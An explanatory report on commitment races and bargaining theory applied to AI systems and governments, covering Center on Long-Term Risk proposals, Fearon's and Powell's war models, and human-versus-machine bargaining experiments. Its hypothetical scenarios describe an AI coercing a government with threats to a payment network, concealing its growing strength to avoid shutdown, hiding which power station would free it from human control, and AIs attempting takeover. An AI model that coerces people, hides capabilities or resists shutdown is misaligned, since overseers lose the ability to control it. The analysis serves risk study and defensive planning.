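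The guarantee could also encourage recklessness. If a clash is worth 2 to each driver, driving on is never worse than swerving, and it is better whenever the other driver swerves. Both might then always drive on and get 2, less than the 2.67 they would average without the agreement or the ability to commit. The agreement is guaranteed to leave the drivers no worse off only if they make the same demands they would have made without it.

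The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two ways to rule out such inflated demands. The first would require an agent to make the same demand whether or not its opponent joins the agreement. The second would require it to make the demand it would have chosen if it had known from the start that the opponent wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% without the prospect of an agreement, passes only the first test. The agenda leaves open whether opponents would insist on the second, stricter one.

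DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players don't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. According to the agenda, this assumption might fail if agents respond to crude signs, such as whether an opponent uses these agreements at all. The agenda also describes a flaw in the 2024 algorithm. Because the algorithm offers its fallback unconditionally, an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but the group hasn't yet confirmed that it does.

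A legislature could write a conditional commitment into law. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention climate bills that would bind a country depending on the terms of other countries' bills. An AI could easily read such a law, but officials can't read a language model in the same way. They would also have to know how the model would have responded to a different law. Officials could take part more safely if the AI bargained through a short, separate program that engineers could inspect.

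An agreement between two AIs may do little for anyone else. In the agenda's example, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep both demands but replace the doomsday device with attempts by both AIs to take over. People would presumably prefer this to the device, but they would still be caught in a fight for control, and neither AI would have consulted them.

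### What the 2026 agenda would test

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks that hasty choices could rule them out. It plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, including when a user asks for one. Other tests would check whether models suggest safe Pareto improvements where they would clearly help, understand how they are defined, and look for relevant information before a high-stakes decision.

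The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. Later tests could use games such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The researchers would also check whether models do better after reading about safe Pareto improvements. They have found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, but describe this evidence as anecdotal. They expect clear failures in only a small share of high-stakes cases and are unsure how well results from current models will apply to future models.

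Early choices could prevent these agreements by leaving an AI unable to make one or by removing the other side's reason to accept one.

Developers might reasonably forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. But if a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to reach a human. It describes the added risk as minimal, though an AI that wanted different values would have a motive to claim that nobody was available.

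Opponents may refuse to go along with a surrogate goal if the AI sets its demands before adopting it. An AI that knows it will adopt the goal later expects future threats to target something it doesn't yet care about, so it has little reason to moderate its demands. Adopting the goal first gives it a reason, because it already cares about what will be threatened when it decides how much to demand. The agenda suggests that opponents may insist on this order.

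A law that forbade ministers to make any agreement with a threatening AI would strengthen their refusal to concede, but it would also stop them from agreeing to a less destructive result if neither side gave way.

### Waiting until more is known

Since nobody yet knows the best way to bargain, a party could avoid committing now and let better-informed successors decide how to bargain. A government might appoint a commission to study the question, and an AI might leave the decision to a more capable model.

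Others can exploit a party that waits before committing. In the game of chicken, a driver who announces that she will watch and then make the best response gives her opponent a reason to throw out his steering wheel. To protect herself, she has to decide in advance how she will respond to any commitment he makes while she waits. A parliament could similarly forbid concessions to any demand an AI makes during a year-long inquiry. This law is itself a commitment, and it leads to conflict if the AI has bound itself to its demand without taking the law into account.

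Parties that wait can also miss the chance for a safe Pareto improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that efforts to make models more cautious could delay the commitments that such agreements require. In the payment network example, a government still studying its options on the thirtieth day would have refused by default.

### A claimed solution and its correction

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that agents have plenty of time to think, because an agent only has to commit before it reads the other's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for others to simulate. On this view, two careful agents could each work out what is fair without looking at the other, and make demands that nearly match.

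The post also has a rule for small mismatches. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each loss triggers a further, smaller punishment, until both agents are left with 47%. The extra punishment discourages greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope that the other would ask for only 30%, and still get 49% if the other asked for more.

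Larger mismatches cause much larger losses. Under the same rule, two agents that each demanded 60% would each keep 20%, and if each demanded two thirds, they would keep nothing. The two AIs that demanded 66.7 and 50 of the 100 megawatts would end up with about 33 and 17. That is better than all-out war, but it wastes half the electricity.

On 13 April 2025, the author added that the solution might fail if agents couldn't avoid accidentally imagining each other accurately, and gave it a 75% chance of working. Three days later, they reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might decide to yield to any opponent that had made itself completely inflexible before realising that the agent would yield. If enough agents adopt this exception, blind inflexibility becomes a winning strategy again and the race may return, even though the exception seems harmless because it rewards only opponents that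 didn't know about it.

The author still thought the rule could keep a small overlap from growing into a disaster, but no longer claimed that resisting the other side's influence was easy. According to a reply under the post, the argument applies only to superintelligences that have to bargain with each other, since one that faced humanity alone would just take what it wanted.

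## How relative power limits what a first commitment can win

An AI has little to gain from threats if it can already take what it wants or if it can do little damage. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post *The Commitment Races problem* used this point to argue that commitment races matter less than Kokotajlo thought. Suppose the worst an AI can do to its victim is X, measured by how much the victim would mind. However skilfully the AI bargains, it can't make the victim accept a loss greater than X, because the victim would do better by refusing.

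If losing the payment network would cost the country $30 billion, the government might hand over power stations worth $20 billion to save it, but not assets worth $50 billion. The AI may be able to win close to $30 billion by committing first, but committing even earlier won't get it more. It could exceed that limit by repeating the threat. Three demands of $20 billion, each made after the government had met the last, would cost the country $60 billion, so ministers who expected further demands would refuse the first.

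The commenter concluded that blackmail matters only between parties of similar strength, or when destroying is much easier than creating, and thought both cases unlikely. The second seems more likely when an AI faces a government, since a program could take just an afternoon to erase a network that took decades to build.

Kokotajlo agreed that raw power may well be worth more than bargaining power, but replied that agents able to commit might still race to do so. He also conceded that one AI on Earth might gain so large an advantage that such bargaining wouldn't matter much, particularly if commitments were hard to prove and direct methods were easier.

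### The range of possible deals

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why states fight even though fighting destroys things they could have shared. An example in the paper shows how much room they have to bargain. Two states bargain over $100, and either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each side between $31 and $69.

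The same calculation applies to a conflict between an AI and people. Suppose the AI would win with probability p, and the winner would take everything in dispute. Fighting would reduce the AI's payoff by a and people's by h, both measured as shares of what is in dispute. On average, the AI would get p − a from a conflict and people would get 1 − p − h. The AI prefers a deal if its share is above p − a, and people prefer one if the AI's share is below p + h. The bargaining range therefore runs from p − a to p + h, cut off at 0 and 1 because the AI's share can't fall outside those limits.

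| AI's chance of winning | Cost to the AI | Cost to people | AI's share in a deal both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.22 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.79 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 to 0.92 |

A first mover can hope to get almost all of this range. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes a state that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The state offers its opponent exactly what the opponent would get by fighting, and keeps everything saved by avoiding the fight. A party that binds itself to a demand before the other has committed is in much the same position. In the first row of the table, the AI would get nearly 0.7 if it committed first and only a little over 0.3 if people did. The order of commitment can therefore change the AI's share by up to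 0.4, the sum of the two costs.

Equal strength is neither sufficient nor necessary for the order of commitment to matter much. When each side has an even chance of winning but a conflict would reduce each side's payoff by 0.01, committing first can change the AI's share by just 0.02. In the last row, the AI would nearly always lose a conflict that would reduce people's payoff by 0.9, yet it could demand a share of up to 0.92 by committing first. This is the commenter's case of an agent that is much better at destroying than at creating.

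The commenter's limit also follows from the model. If the AI has almost no chance of winning, p + h is almost equal to h, so it can gain little more than the harm it threatens. Because the model measures costs as shares of what is in dispute, the same threat can be strong in one dispute and weak in another. A threatened loss of $30 billion is 1.5 times the value of power stations worth $20 billion, so the AI could demand all of them. If it demanded control of an economy worth $2,000 billion, the same loss would be only 1.5% of the economy's value.

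An AI can raise h by binding itself to a more destructive conflict than it would otherwise choose. Without such a commitment, it might respond to a refusal with a lawsuit or a short interruption of service. If it binds itself to erasing the network, it can ask for more, but both sides lose more if the government refuses. How much it can raise h still depends on how much damage it can do and on whether ministers believe that it has bound itself.

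### Demanding too much

The AI may not know where the range ends. Suppose it has an even chance of winning a conflict that would do it 0.2 of damage, but it doesn't know whether the damage to people would be 0.1 or 0.2. A demand for just under 0.6 succeeds either way. A demand for just under 0.7 succeeds only if the damage to people would be 0.2, and otherwise starts a conflict that leaves the AI with 0.3 on average. The larger demand is better for the AI only if the chance of the higher damage is above three quarters. If the AI correctly puts that chance at 80%, it will make the larger demand and end up in a conflict one time in five.

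An AI that rushed to commit before studying the country's backup systems would have to guess this number. Asking for less would leave room for error but reduce the benefit of committing first.

People may also misjudge the AI's chance of winning. In Fearon's example, if both states were certain of victory, each would expect $80 from a war, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it said its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win might have given away its advantage.

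An AI that could defeat a country's defences would have difficulty proving it, just as it would have difficulty proving that it had bound itself. If it kept secret which weaknesses it planned to use, ministers might refuse a demand that they would have accepted if they had known what it could do.

### Where a real system would fall

If people can stop an AI with little loss to themselves, it can win little by committing, however early it does so. This requires its operators to control every machine it runs on, and the country to have another way to make payments while engineers repair the payment network. If the AI had a 2% chance of winning a conflict, and people would lose the equivalent of 1% of what is at stake by fighting it, the AI could get at most 3% of the stake. A government can test part of this in advance by switching the network off for a few hours and seeing whether shops can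 still trade.

The order of commitments matters most when each side can badly hurt the other. For example, an AI might run a network that nobody else knows how to operate, while the government controls the electricity to its data centres. If the AI had an even chance of winning a conflict, but the harm it suffered would equal half the value of what was at stake, it would expect to gain nothing by fighting. A government that committed first could then leave it with almost nothing. How much a power cut would hurt an AI depends on what it wants. An AI with copies abroad might lose little, and an AI that cared only about a task it had already finished might lose nothing.

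At the other extreme, an AI that could take whatever it wanted with little loss to itself would gain almost nothing by committing first, and people couldn't protect themselves by committing first either. To reach this position, the AI would have to overcome or avoid the police, the army and the engineers who tried to disconnect it, and keep its power stations and chip factories running without human help. As long as it needed people for that work, it would lose a lot in a conflict. If it had a 99% chance of winning but fighting would lose it the equivalent of 20% of what was at stake, it would still prefer a deal that left people with up to 21%.

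People can sometimes deliberately make themselves harder to subjugate. Fearon mentions that small states and groups, such as Finland and the Chechens, may fight a losing war against a larger power to gain a reputation for this. The strategy makes sense only if the reputation will help in a later dispute. If an AI permanently disarmed a people, they would have no later chance to use that reputation.

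Nobody has measured p, a and h for a real AI system. Security exercises can give a rough idea of whether defenders would notice an attack in time, and planned outages can show how much a country depends on a service. Estimating what the AI could lose is harder, because it requires knowing what the AI values, and a bargaining AI has a reason to understate this loss.

### Speed that changes who would win

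An AI can use its speed to commit early, or to gain control of something before anyone has prepared a defence. Committing early gets it a better deal within the bargaining range, while gaining control raises its chance of winning a conflict and so shifts the whole range in its favour. If that chance rose from 50% to 80% and each side's cost of conflict stayed at 0.2, the range would move from 0.3–0.7 to 0.6–1. The AI would then get at least 0.6 even if people committed first.

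The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study the race between attack and defence in a draft paper about how many powerful AIs are likely to survive. In their model, one AI comes into existence before another and prepares to disempower it permanently. The second has to put up a defence before the attack arrives. If the second starts later by a lag L, the first wins whenever

attack time < L + defence time.

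In examples where the lag and the preparation times vary at random, the first AI wins about 0.3% of the time when the lag averages 15 units of time, preparing an attack takes 30 and preparing a defence takes 3. It almost always wins when the lag averages 60 and preparing an attack takes 6.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wrote about AIs fighting each other, but their inequality also fits an AI and a government if L is the time the government takes to notice. Suppose the AI needs ten days to gain control of the payment network, and the government needs three days to notice and five to lock it out. The government finishes two days early, but it would be a day too late if the AI needed only seven days. Speeding up further, even to seven minutes, wouldn't change who won.

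The inequality also suggests that governments should first reduce whichever delay is longest. A government that took 84 days to learn of an intrusion, as Australia's did in the Medicare case, would gain almost nothing from responding in one day instead of five, but the faster response might decide the outcome if the government could learn of the intrusion within a day.

How quickly each side prepares depends partly on how much it invests. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity research to argue that if an attacker and a defender each find one weakness in the same system, they have probably found different ones, so the defender repairs the wrong one and the attacker gets in. If the defender spends enough to find nearly all the weaknesses, the advantage may shift to the defence. Faster AI systems could help attackers or defenders, so AI progress alone doesn't determine which side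 benefits.

Their paper also suggests that people could keep some influence among several powerful AIs by joining a coalition, as small states do. In Fearon's terms, allies would lower a hostile AI's chance of winning and increase the cost of fighting. This would help only if the allies had their own reasons to protect people. The paper warns that people could become casualties of a long conflict between AIs.

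### When each side fears a surprise attack

Speed can also make a peaceful deal impossible to keep. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate later.

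An AI that people can switch off may be in this position. Suppose it would win 90% of the time if it attacked before people reacted, but only 10% of the time if they moved to switch it off first. If fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2, the AI would keep to a deal only if its share were at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and people would keep to it only if the AI's share were at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. No division meets both conditions, although both sides would prefer many divisions to an open fight.

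In general, a stable deal exists only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the two sides' combined costs. Here the advantage is 0.8 and the combined costs are 0.4, so no stable deal exists. Neither side can solve this by binding itself to a larger demand. Each needs a way to show that it won't attack, or an arrangement that makes a surprise attack less useful. A separate payment system would lower the AI's chance of success if it attacked first. Requiring officials to give notice before a shutdown would reassure the AI, but ministers could hardly agree to that while the AI could still use the warning to attack.

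Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. In July 1914, European leaders believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that these advantages make other disputes harder to settle, by shrinking the range of deals that both sides would keep. The difference between 10% and 90% in the example is also an assumption, and it would be smaller if operators could stop the AI after its attack had begun.

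### When the AI is getting stronger

We have assumed so far that the AI's chance of winning stays the same throughout the dispute. If people expect it to rise, they may have a reason to act before it does, even if the AI hasn't threatened them.

Suppose people and an AI dispute something worth 1 a year. The AI would win a conflict 20% of the time this year and 80% of the time from next year on, and a conflict would permanently destroy a fifth of what is in dispute. If people fight now, they have an 80% chance of keeping the remaining four fifths, which is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year on average. If they wait, they can keep everything this year. But from next year the AI could get an average of 0.64 a year by fighting, so people would have to give it that much to avoid a conflict and would keep only 0.36.

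Over ten years, fighting now gives people 6.4 on average, while waiting gives them at most 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24. Both sides know the odds and neither wants to destroy anything, but people still do better by fighting now because of the deals they would have to accept later. Fearon stresses that states can likewise have reason to attack a growing rival, even if they don't expect it to ever attack them.

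Both sides would be better off with a deal in which the AI took 0.3 every year and left people 0.7, because people expect only 0.64 from fighting and the AI expects only 0.16. But next year the AI could demand 0.64, so people have no reason to trust its offer to keep taking 0.3. The AI would benefit most from committing to restrain itself, and it would benefit more the sooner people could verify that commitment.

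Powell traces preventive wars, surprise attacks and some territorial disputes to the same cause. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, people who care as much about later years as about this one should fight if they expect the AI's chance of winning to rise above 45%. If that chance rose only to 30% and stayed there, they could keep 0.76 a year without a fight. Several small rises in quick succession can have the same effect as one large rise.

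Fast AI progress could also make conflict more likely in a way that doesn't involve a commitment race. An AI that expected to be much stronger in a year would have a reason to hide this, since people who knew might shut it down. Once people discovered the concealment, they would have less reason to believe any promise the AI made.

In Fearon's example from before the First World War, German leaders feared that Russia's growing power would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, where it could endanger their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack. But everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have no reason to keep the promise, and that Austria would have to accept whatever Russia did. Fearon doesn't think this caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

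A growing power can also give up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, and sometimes did, which reduced the rivals' temptation to attack. An AI might similarly agree to run only on machines that a public body controlled, or hand over the keys to systems it could use as weapons. Either step would be more reliable than a promise if the AI couldn't reverse it.

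People could also remove their own reason to attack by committing now to fight rather than accept larger demands later. If the AI believed them, it would gain less from becoming stronger. But they would have to keep their word even when the AI was likely to win, which is hard for a government that holds elections in the meantime.

### Demands that make the next demand stronger

Once the AI in the payment network example has the power stations, the government can no longer cut off its electricity, so the AI has a better chance of winning the next dispute and less to lose from one. Ministers who would otherwise trade the stations for the network might refuse because of what the AI could demand afterwards.

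Fearon illustrates this with the Winter War of 1939. The Soviet Union wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands themselves were worth little compared with a war. But Finland's leaders did not trust Stalin to stop there, and he had no convincing way to promise that he would.

Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which the weaker side never fights early, as long as each small concession shifts power only slightly. The stronger side asks for a little at a time, always an amount the weaker side is just willing to accept, so the weaker side can end up conceding a great deal without a war. Fighting starts when a single concession would cause a sudden jump in power, as the loss of a mountain pass might.

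An AI that asked for one power station at a time might therefore gain more than one that demanded them all at once. The exception would be the station that finally allowed the AI's data centres to run without the national grid. That station might produce no more electricity than the others, but by giving it up the government would lose its main way of stopping the AI. Ministers need to identify that station before the AI asks for it, and an AI that understood the grid better than they did could try to hide its importance.

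### What the model leaves out

Fearon's bargaining range is guaranteed to exist only if both sides like getting half of what is in dispute for certain at least as much as a 50% chance of getting all of it. An AI might prefer the gamble. If its goal required nearly all of a country's electricity, a deal that gave it 70% would be useless to it, and it might prefer even a small chance of winning everything.

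Powell argues that both sides could still do better than fighting. They could avoid the destruction by drawing lots, with each side given the same odds of winning that it would have in a conflict. Fearon reports that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families for this reason. But after the draw, the loser is supposed to hand over everything while it still has the means to fight, so an AI and a government would need a way to enforce the result against whichever of them lost.

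The resources needed to guard against an attack can also lead to conflict when power isn't shifting. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight once if deterring an attack forever would use more resources. In the earlier example, people could expect 0.64 a year from fighting while the AI was still weak. If guarding against it used up 0.4 a year, peace would leave them with only 0.6, and they might choose to shut it down even if it never became more powerful. Monitoring that used fewer resources would then help the AI as well as the people guarding against it.

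More information doesn't always prevent conflict. Powell discusses British leaders in the 1930s, who were unsure how much Hitler wanted. As they learned more, they became more confident that no concession they were willing to make would satisfy him. An AI's records might convince officials that a few power stations would satisfy it. If officials instead learned that nothing would, they could act sooner.

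These models can't predict whether a particular dispute will end in conflict. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. For an AI and a government, the bargaining range would show which demands could succeed, but the outcome might depend on a misread message or on which minister was present.

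Fearon also treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears all of a war's losses. He sets aside cases in which leaders gain from a war and their citizens bear the losses, though he considers them very important in practice. An AI may be able to choose whom it threatens. If the failure of a payment network would cost the country $30 billion but cost the company that runs it only its annual profit, the company might refuse a demand that the country would rather meet. If the demand were for public money, the company might urge the government to pay.

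## Experiments with people and with language models

Game theorists can calculate the worst deal that ministers should accept from an AI that has committed first. Real people sometimes refuse such deals out of anger, and they may treat a machine differently from a person. Experimenters have tested parts of this in the laboratory, but few experiments meet all three conditions that would bring them close to the case of a fast AI: someone can make a binding commitment, the other side can refuse, and one side's speed varies.

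### A bidding war against a machine

In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), 1,395 people in the United Kingdom bid against another person or a computer program. They formed 1,033 pairs, counting a person and a program as a pair, and each pair played 30 rounds.

In each round, two players compete for a prize of 100 points. Clicking raises a player's bid to 5 points above the highest bid so far. When the round ends, the higher bidder wins the prize, but both players lose the points they last bid. Only the player who is behind can end the round, by conceding or by doing nothing for ten seconds.

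Under these rules, if one player has bid 95 and the other 100, the first loses 95 points by conceding but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The other player then faces the same choice, so the bidding can climb past the value of the prize. In 14% of pairs, the average closing price over the 30 rounds was above 100.

Players in this game cannot commit to keep bidding, but a player can raise her own bid while she is already ahead. This adds 5 points to what she will pay and forces her opponent to bid 5 points more to retake the lead. It is the closest a player can come to a first move that shows determination, and people did it often. Such raises made up slightly more than half of what the typical participant added to the price.

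People might bid differently against a machine because it plays differently, or only because they have been told it is a machine. To separate the two, Ferraz and Houf varied both the opponent and what they truthfully told participants about it. Some participants read that they faced a human, some that they faced "an AI", and some that they faced an AI trained either to imitate humans or to play optimally. Others read that the opponent was equally likely to be either of two of these, or read only that they faced "an opponent".

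When people faced another person described only as "an opponent", their median price was about 56 points. The table gives the estimated effect of each description, regardless of who or what the opponent really was.

| Opponent that the description named as certain or possible | Change in median price |
|---|---|
| A human | +6.7 points |
| An AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 points |
| An AI, with no further detail | no detectable change |
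| An AI trained to imitate humans | no detectable change |

The word "AI" alone therefore made no measurable difference. People who thought they might be facing a machine that played optimally held back when they were already ahead, raising their own bids about 0.7 fewer times a round than the group that read only "an opponent", which averaged 1.2. The human label had the opposite effect, adding about 0.6. Neither label detectably changed how often people answered a bid that had put them behind. Ferraz and Houf suggest that pushing ahead may look futile against an optimal player, but they had not planned this part of the analysis in advance.

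If officials reacted in the same way, they would press an advantage less hard against a machine with a reputation for optimal play, but they would not give in sooner from a weak position. The reputation could have this effect even if it were undeserved. The program trained to play optimally typically lost 85 points over 30 rounds, although a minority of very good results raised its average to a gain of 171.

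The labels worked even though many people seem not to have believed them. After the last round, 61% of the people correctly told that their opponent was human guessed that it had been an AI. They may have believed the label while bidding, since nobody asked them until the end.

### What the opponent's pace did

Ferraz and Houf also checked whether people backed down when their opponent bid quickly. In 137,356 moments when a participant had just fallen behind, they compared the speed of the opponent's last bid with the participant's decision to go on or stop. When the opponent was a person described only as "an opponent", a bid one standard deviation faster changed the participant's chance of going on by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 0.7). Describing the opponent differently did not measurably change this effect.

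So people did not treat a quick bid as a reason to give up, but no opponent bid faster than a person can. Ferraz and Houf trained the programs on about 104,000 actions by human players and also had them copy human response times. The programs took a median of 1.07 seconds to bid, compared with 0.68 seconds for human opponents.

A program running at full machine speed could have changed the game even if its speed intimidated nobody. These programs never conceded when they were only one step behind, so a person could beat them only by raising twice before they responded. A program that followed the same rule but responded within a few milliseconds would leave no time for a second raise. Nobody could win a round against it, so the best reply would be to concede before bidding. People would concede at the start only after discovering the rule, probably by losing several rounds.

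The programs also made it harder to stop fighting. Among pairs of people, 14.9% ended with both players in profit, sometimes because they took turns winning cheaply. When one player was a program, this fell to 5.1%. The programs had learned from 206 human pairs, of which only 28 ended with both players in profit, so they had few examples of this outcome to copy. Ferraz and Houf point out that other researchers have built machines that sustain cooperation well. An AI that learned bargaining mainly from records of human disputes might have the same gap in its training.

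The overbidding is weak evidence of how people act when they have much to lose. The prize was worth 20 pence, and nobody could lose money. Participants whose total fell below zero received no bonus but kept their fixed fee of £2.10, so once they were several hundred points down, further bids could not reduce their pay. Ferraz and Houf also assigned the descriptions by session and ran the sessions on different days, so some of the differences between labels could come from differences between sessions.

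### Dividing points with GPT-5.4

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment that gave people more room to negotiate than bidders have, who can only continue or stop. In a laboratory at the University of Osaka, 78 people divided 100 points with another participant or with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that now has stronger successors.

The first player offers the second a share. If the second player refuses, he makes a counteroffer. If the first player refuses that, she makes a final offer, and if the second player refuses it, both get nothing. Each delay multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4, so the second player loses more by waiting.

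Two players who cared only about points could work out the result by reasoning backward from the last stage. There, the first player could keep all 100 points, worth 36 to her after two delays. One stage earlier, the second player would have to offer her 60, which is also worth 36 to her after one delay. He would keep 40, worth 16 to him. She could therefore open by offering him 16, and he would have no reason to refuse.

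People almost never did this. Of their 390 opening offers, one was exactly 16 and one was lower. Each participant played ten rounds, paired throughout with people, with GPT-5.4, or with GPT-5.4 under a payment rule that could make its earnings matter to another person.

| | Person against person | Person against GPT-5.4 | The same, with a human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
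| Equal splits, out of 130 offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of offers below 50 that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Average payoff of people who opened | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average payoff of people who responded | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| Rounds without agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered each other, but they accepted unequal offers from the model about as often as from people. In the plain version, all 18 people who rejected an unequal opening offer from GPT-5.4 then asked for a split that, because of the delay, would have left them with less than they had turned down.

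Adding a human beneficiary had a larger effect. Under this rule, a participant had an even chance of receiving the earnings of a copy of GPT-5.4 that had bargained with someone else, so refusing the model's offer could reduce another person's pay. Fu and colleagues did not state this consequence explicitly, but most participants understood the rule, and acceptance of unequal offers rose from 86% to 98%. People seem to find it harder to punish a machine for an unfair offer when doing so also hurts a bystander. In the payment network example, a refusal would hurt every shopkeeper and pensioner.

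The study doesn't isolate the benefit of moving first, because the player who made the first offer also made the last one and lost less from each delay. Together, these advantages should have given her 84 points, but people who opened against GPT-5.4 earned about 56. An opening offer also didn't bind anyone, because a refusal led to another offer. Fu and colleagues recorded how many stages the players needed but did not vary how quickly either side replied.

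### Do people give in more readily to machines?

People in Osaka became more willing to accept unequal offers as the rounds went on. In the last five rounds, they accepted such offers more readily from GPT-5.4 than from other people. Afterwards, those who had bargained with the model reported less anger and disappointment than those who had bargained with people, and were less likely to report rejecting or retaliating against unfair offers. An AI that made people less angry could demand a little more before they refused out of spite.

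Other experiments suggest the opposite. Fu and colleagues report that in a repeated ultimatum game run by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), people rejected bad offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI even when they had to pay for the choice. The results may differ because Osaka participants could make a counteroffer after refusing, which responders in an ultimatum game can't do.

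Some differences may come from what people believe a machine knows. Fu and colleagues also cite Shen and Jin (2024), who used imagined shopping negotiations. Participants adjusted their counteroffers less when the other side was an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. This deference would help an AI that claimed to have calculated exactly how much a country could afford. It would help less if the AI were plainly making a threat, since the accuracy of its estimate would no longer be the main issue.

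These results don't establish a general tendency to defer to or resist machines. None of the experiments had a machine announce that it had made itself unable to back down.

### Refusing a commitment that is certain

Unlike the bidders and the Osaka participants, the students in Huck and Müller's envelope experiment could commit themselves, because a first mover's choice was final before the responder acted. Forty of the students played a version without false reports, in which each responder saw exactly what the first mover had done.

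A first mover who committed to the leader's strategy received 4.80 marks if the responder yielded and 1.60 if he refused. The responder received 2.40 for yielding and 0.80 for refusing. A responder who refused gave up 1.60 marks to reduce the first mover's payoff by 3.20.

First movers committed in 77 of 100 games. Responders yielded 69 times and refused 8 times (about 10%). One responder started punishing in the second round and did so in every later round. First movers who committed still earned more on average, about 4.47 marks compared with about 3.34 for those who did not. Responders would have had to refuse nearly half the time to remove the difference.

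The responders who refused did so even though it meant a certain loss and they would never meet the same first mover again. They could gain nothing except the satisfaction of punishing someone. An AI that relied on ministers to choose whatever left the country best off would make the same mistake as these eight first movers.

Many first movers did not use their advantage, even though it was perfectly visible. Only three of these 23 choices followed a refusal by a responder. Huck and Müller, who watched the sessions, thought that some students had become bored with an easy game and that others may have had a vague concern for fairness. When they added a 1% chance of error, first movers committed more often, in 83% of games. People who can commit first do not always want to, and the same may be true of AI systems.

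People would probably refuse more often than the game suggests. Huck and Müller chose payoffs that ruled out an equal split so that fairness would not dominate the results, which meant that no responder could hold out for half. In Osaka, where an equal split was always available, people turned down about 15% of unequal opening offers from one another, even though they too could lose by refusing.

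Huck and Müller connect their result to experiments on physical timing, in which one player acts before the other but the second player doesn't see the first player's move. Game theorists treat this as equivalent to both players acting at once. In practice, the player who went first sometimes did better, apparently because both players took the order as a sign of which equilibrium to expect. People can therefore let clock time decide a contest that should depend only on logical time. If officials behaved this way towards an AI, they might defer to it only because they knew it had made up its mind before their first meeting. But the players in these experiments were people of similar speed who had no reason to think the order reflected anyone's power.

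### Partners who may be unable to yield

In Huck and Müller's game, everyone knew that a first move was final, but bargainers usually have to guess whether a stubborn opponent can still give way. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied this situation by including bargainers who never moved from their demands among the partners that people might meet. The experiments were based on a theory by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, in which a few such bargainers give everyone else a reason to act like them.

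For example, suppose a hundred bargainers meet in pairs to divide $100. Ten are computers that always demand $70 and never accept less. A person who imitates them also demands $70, hoping to be mistaken for a computer, but settles for an equal split if the other side refuses. Someone who faces a demand for $70 can accept $30 or refuse. If she refuses, she gets $50 from an imitator and nothing from a computer.

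Refusing pays only if more than 60% of those who demand $70 are imitators. As long as no more than 15 people bluff by copying the 10 committed computers, she does better to give in to everyone who demands $70. With 20 computers, the limit would be 30 bluffers.

In Abreu and Gul's theory, bargainers can also wait. Each ordinary bargainer pretends to be obstinate for a time, and the longer he holds out, the more likely it seems that he really can't yield. A bargainer does well if waiting does him little harm, and thinking fast doesn't reduce that harm. An AI that loses more than the government from each week of deadlock would be in the weaker position, even if it worked out its strategy in a second.

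Embrey and colleagues found that people imitated the obstinate bargainers, broadly as the theory predicts. They also found signs of a complementary type, who adjusts their demand to fit the obstinate bargainer's. A few committed bargainers therefore changed how uncommitted people behaved, making some tougher and others more willing to yield.

This could make it harder to deal with many AI systems than with one. If a few systems had visibly committed themselves to large demands and carried out their threats, others could make the same demands without committing themselves. Ministers who couldn't tell the difference might give in to both kinds.

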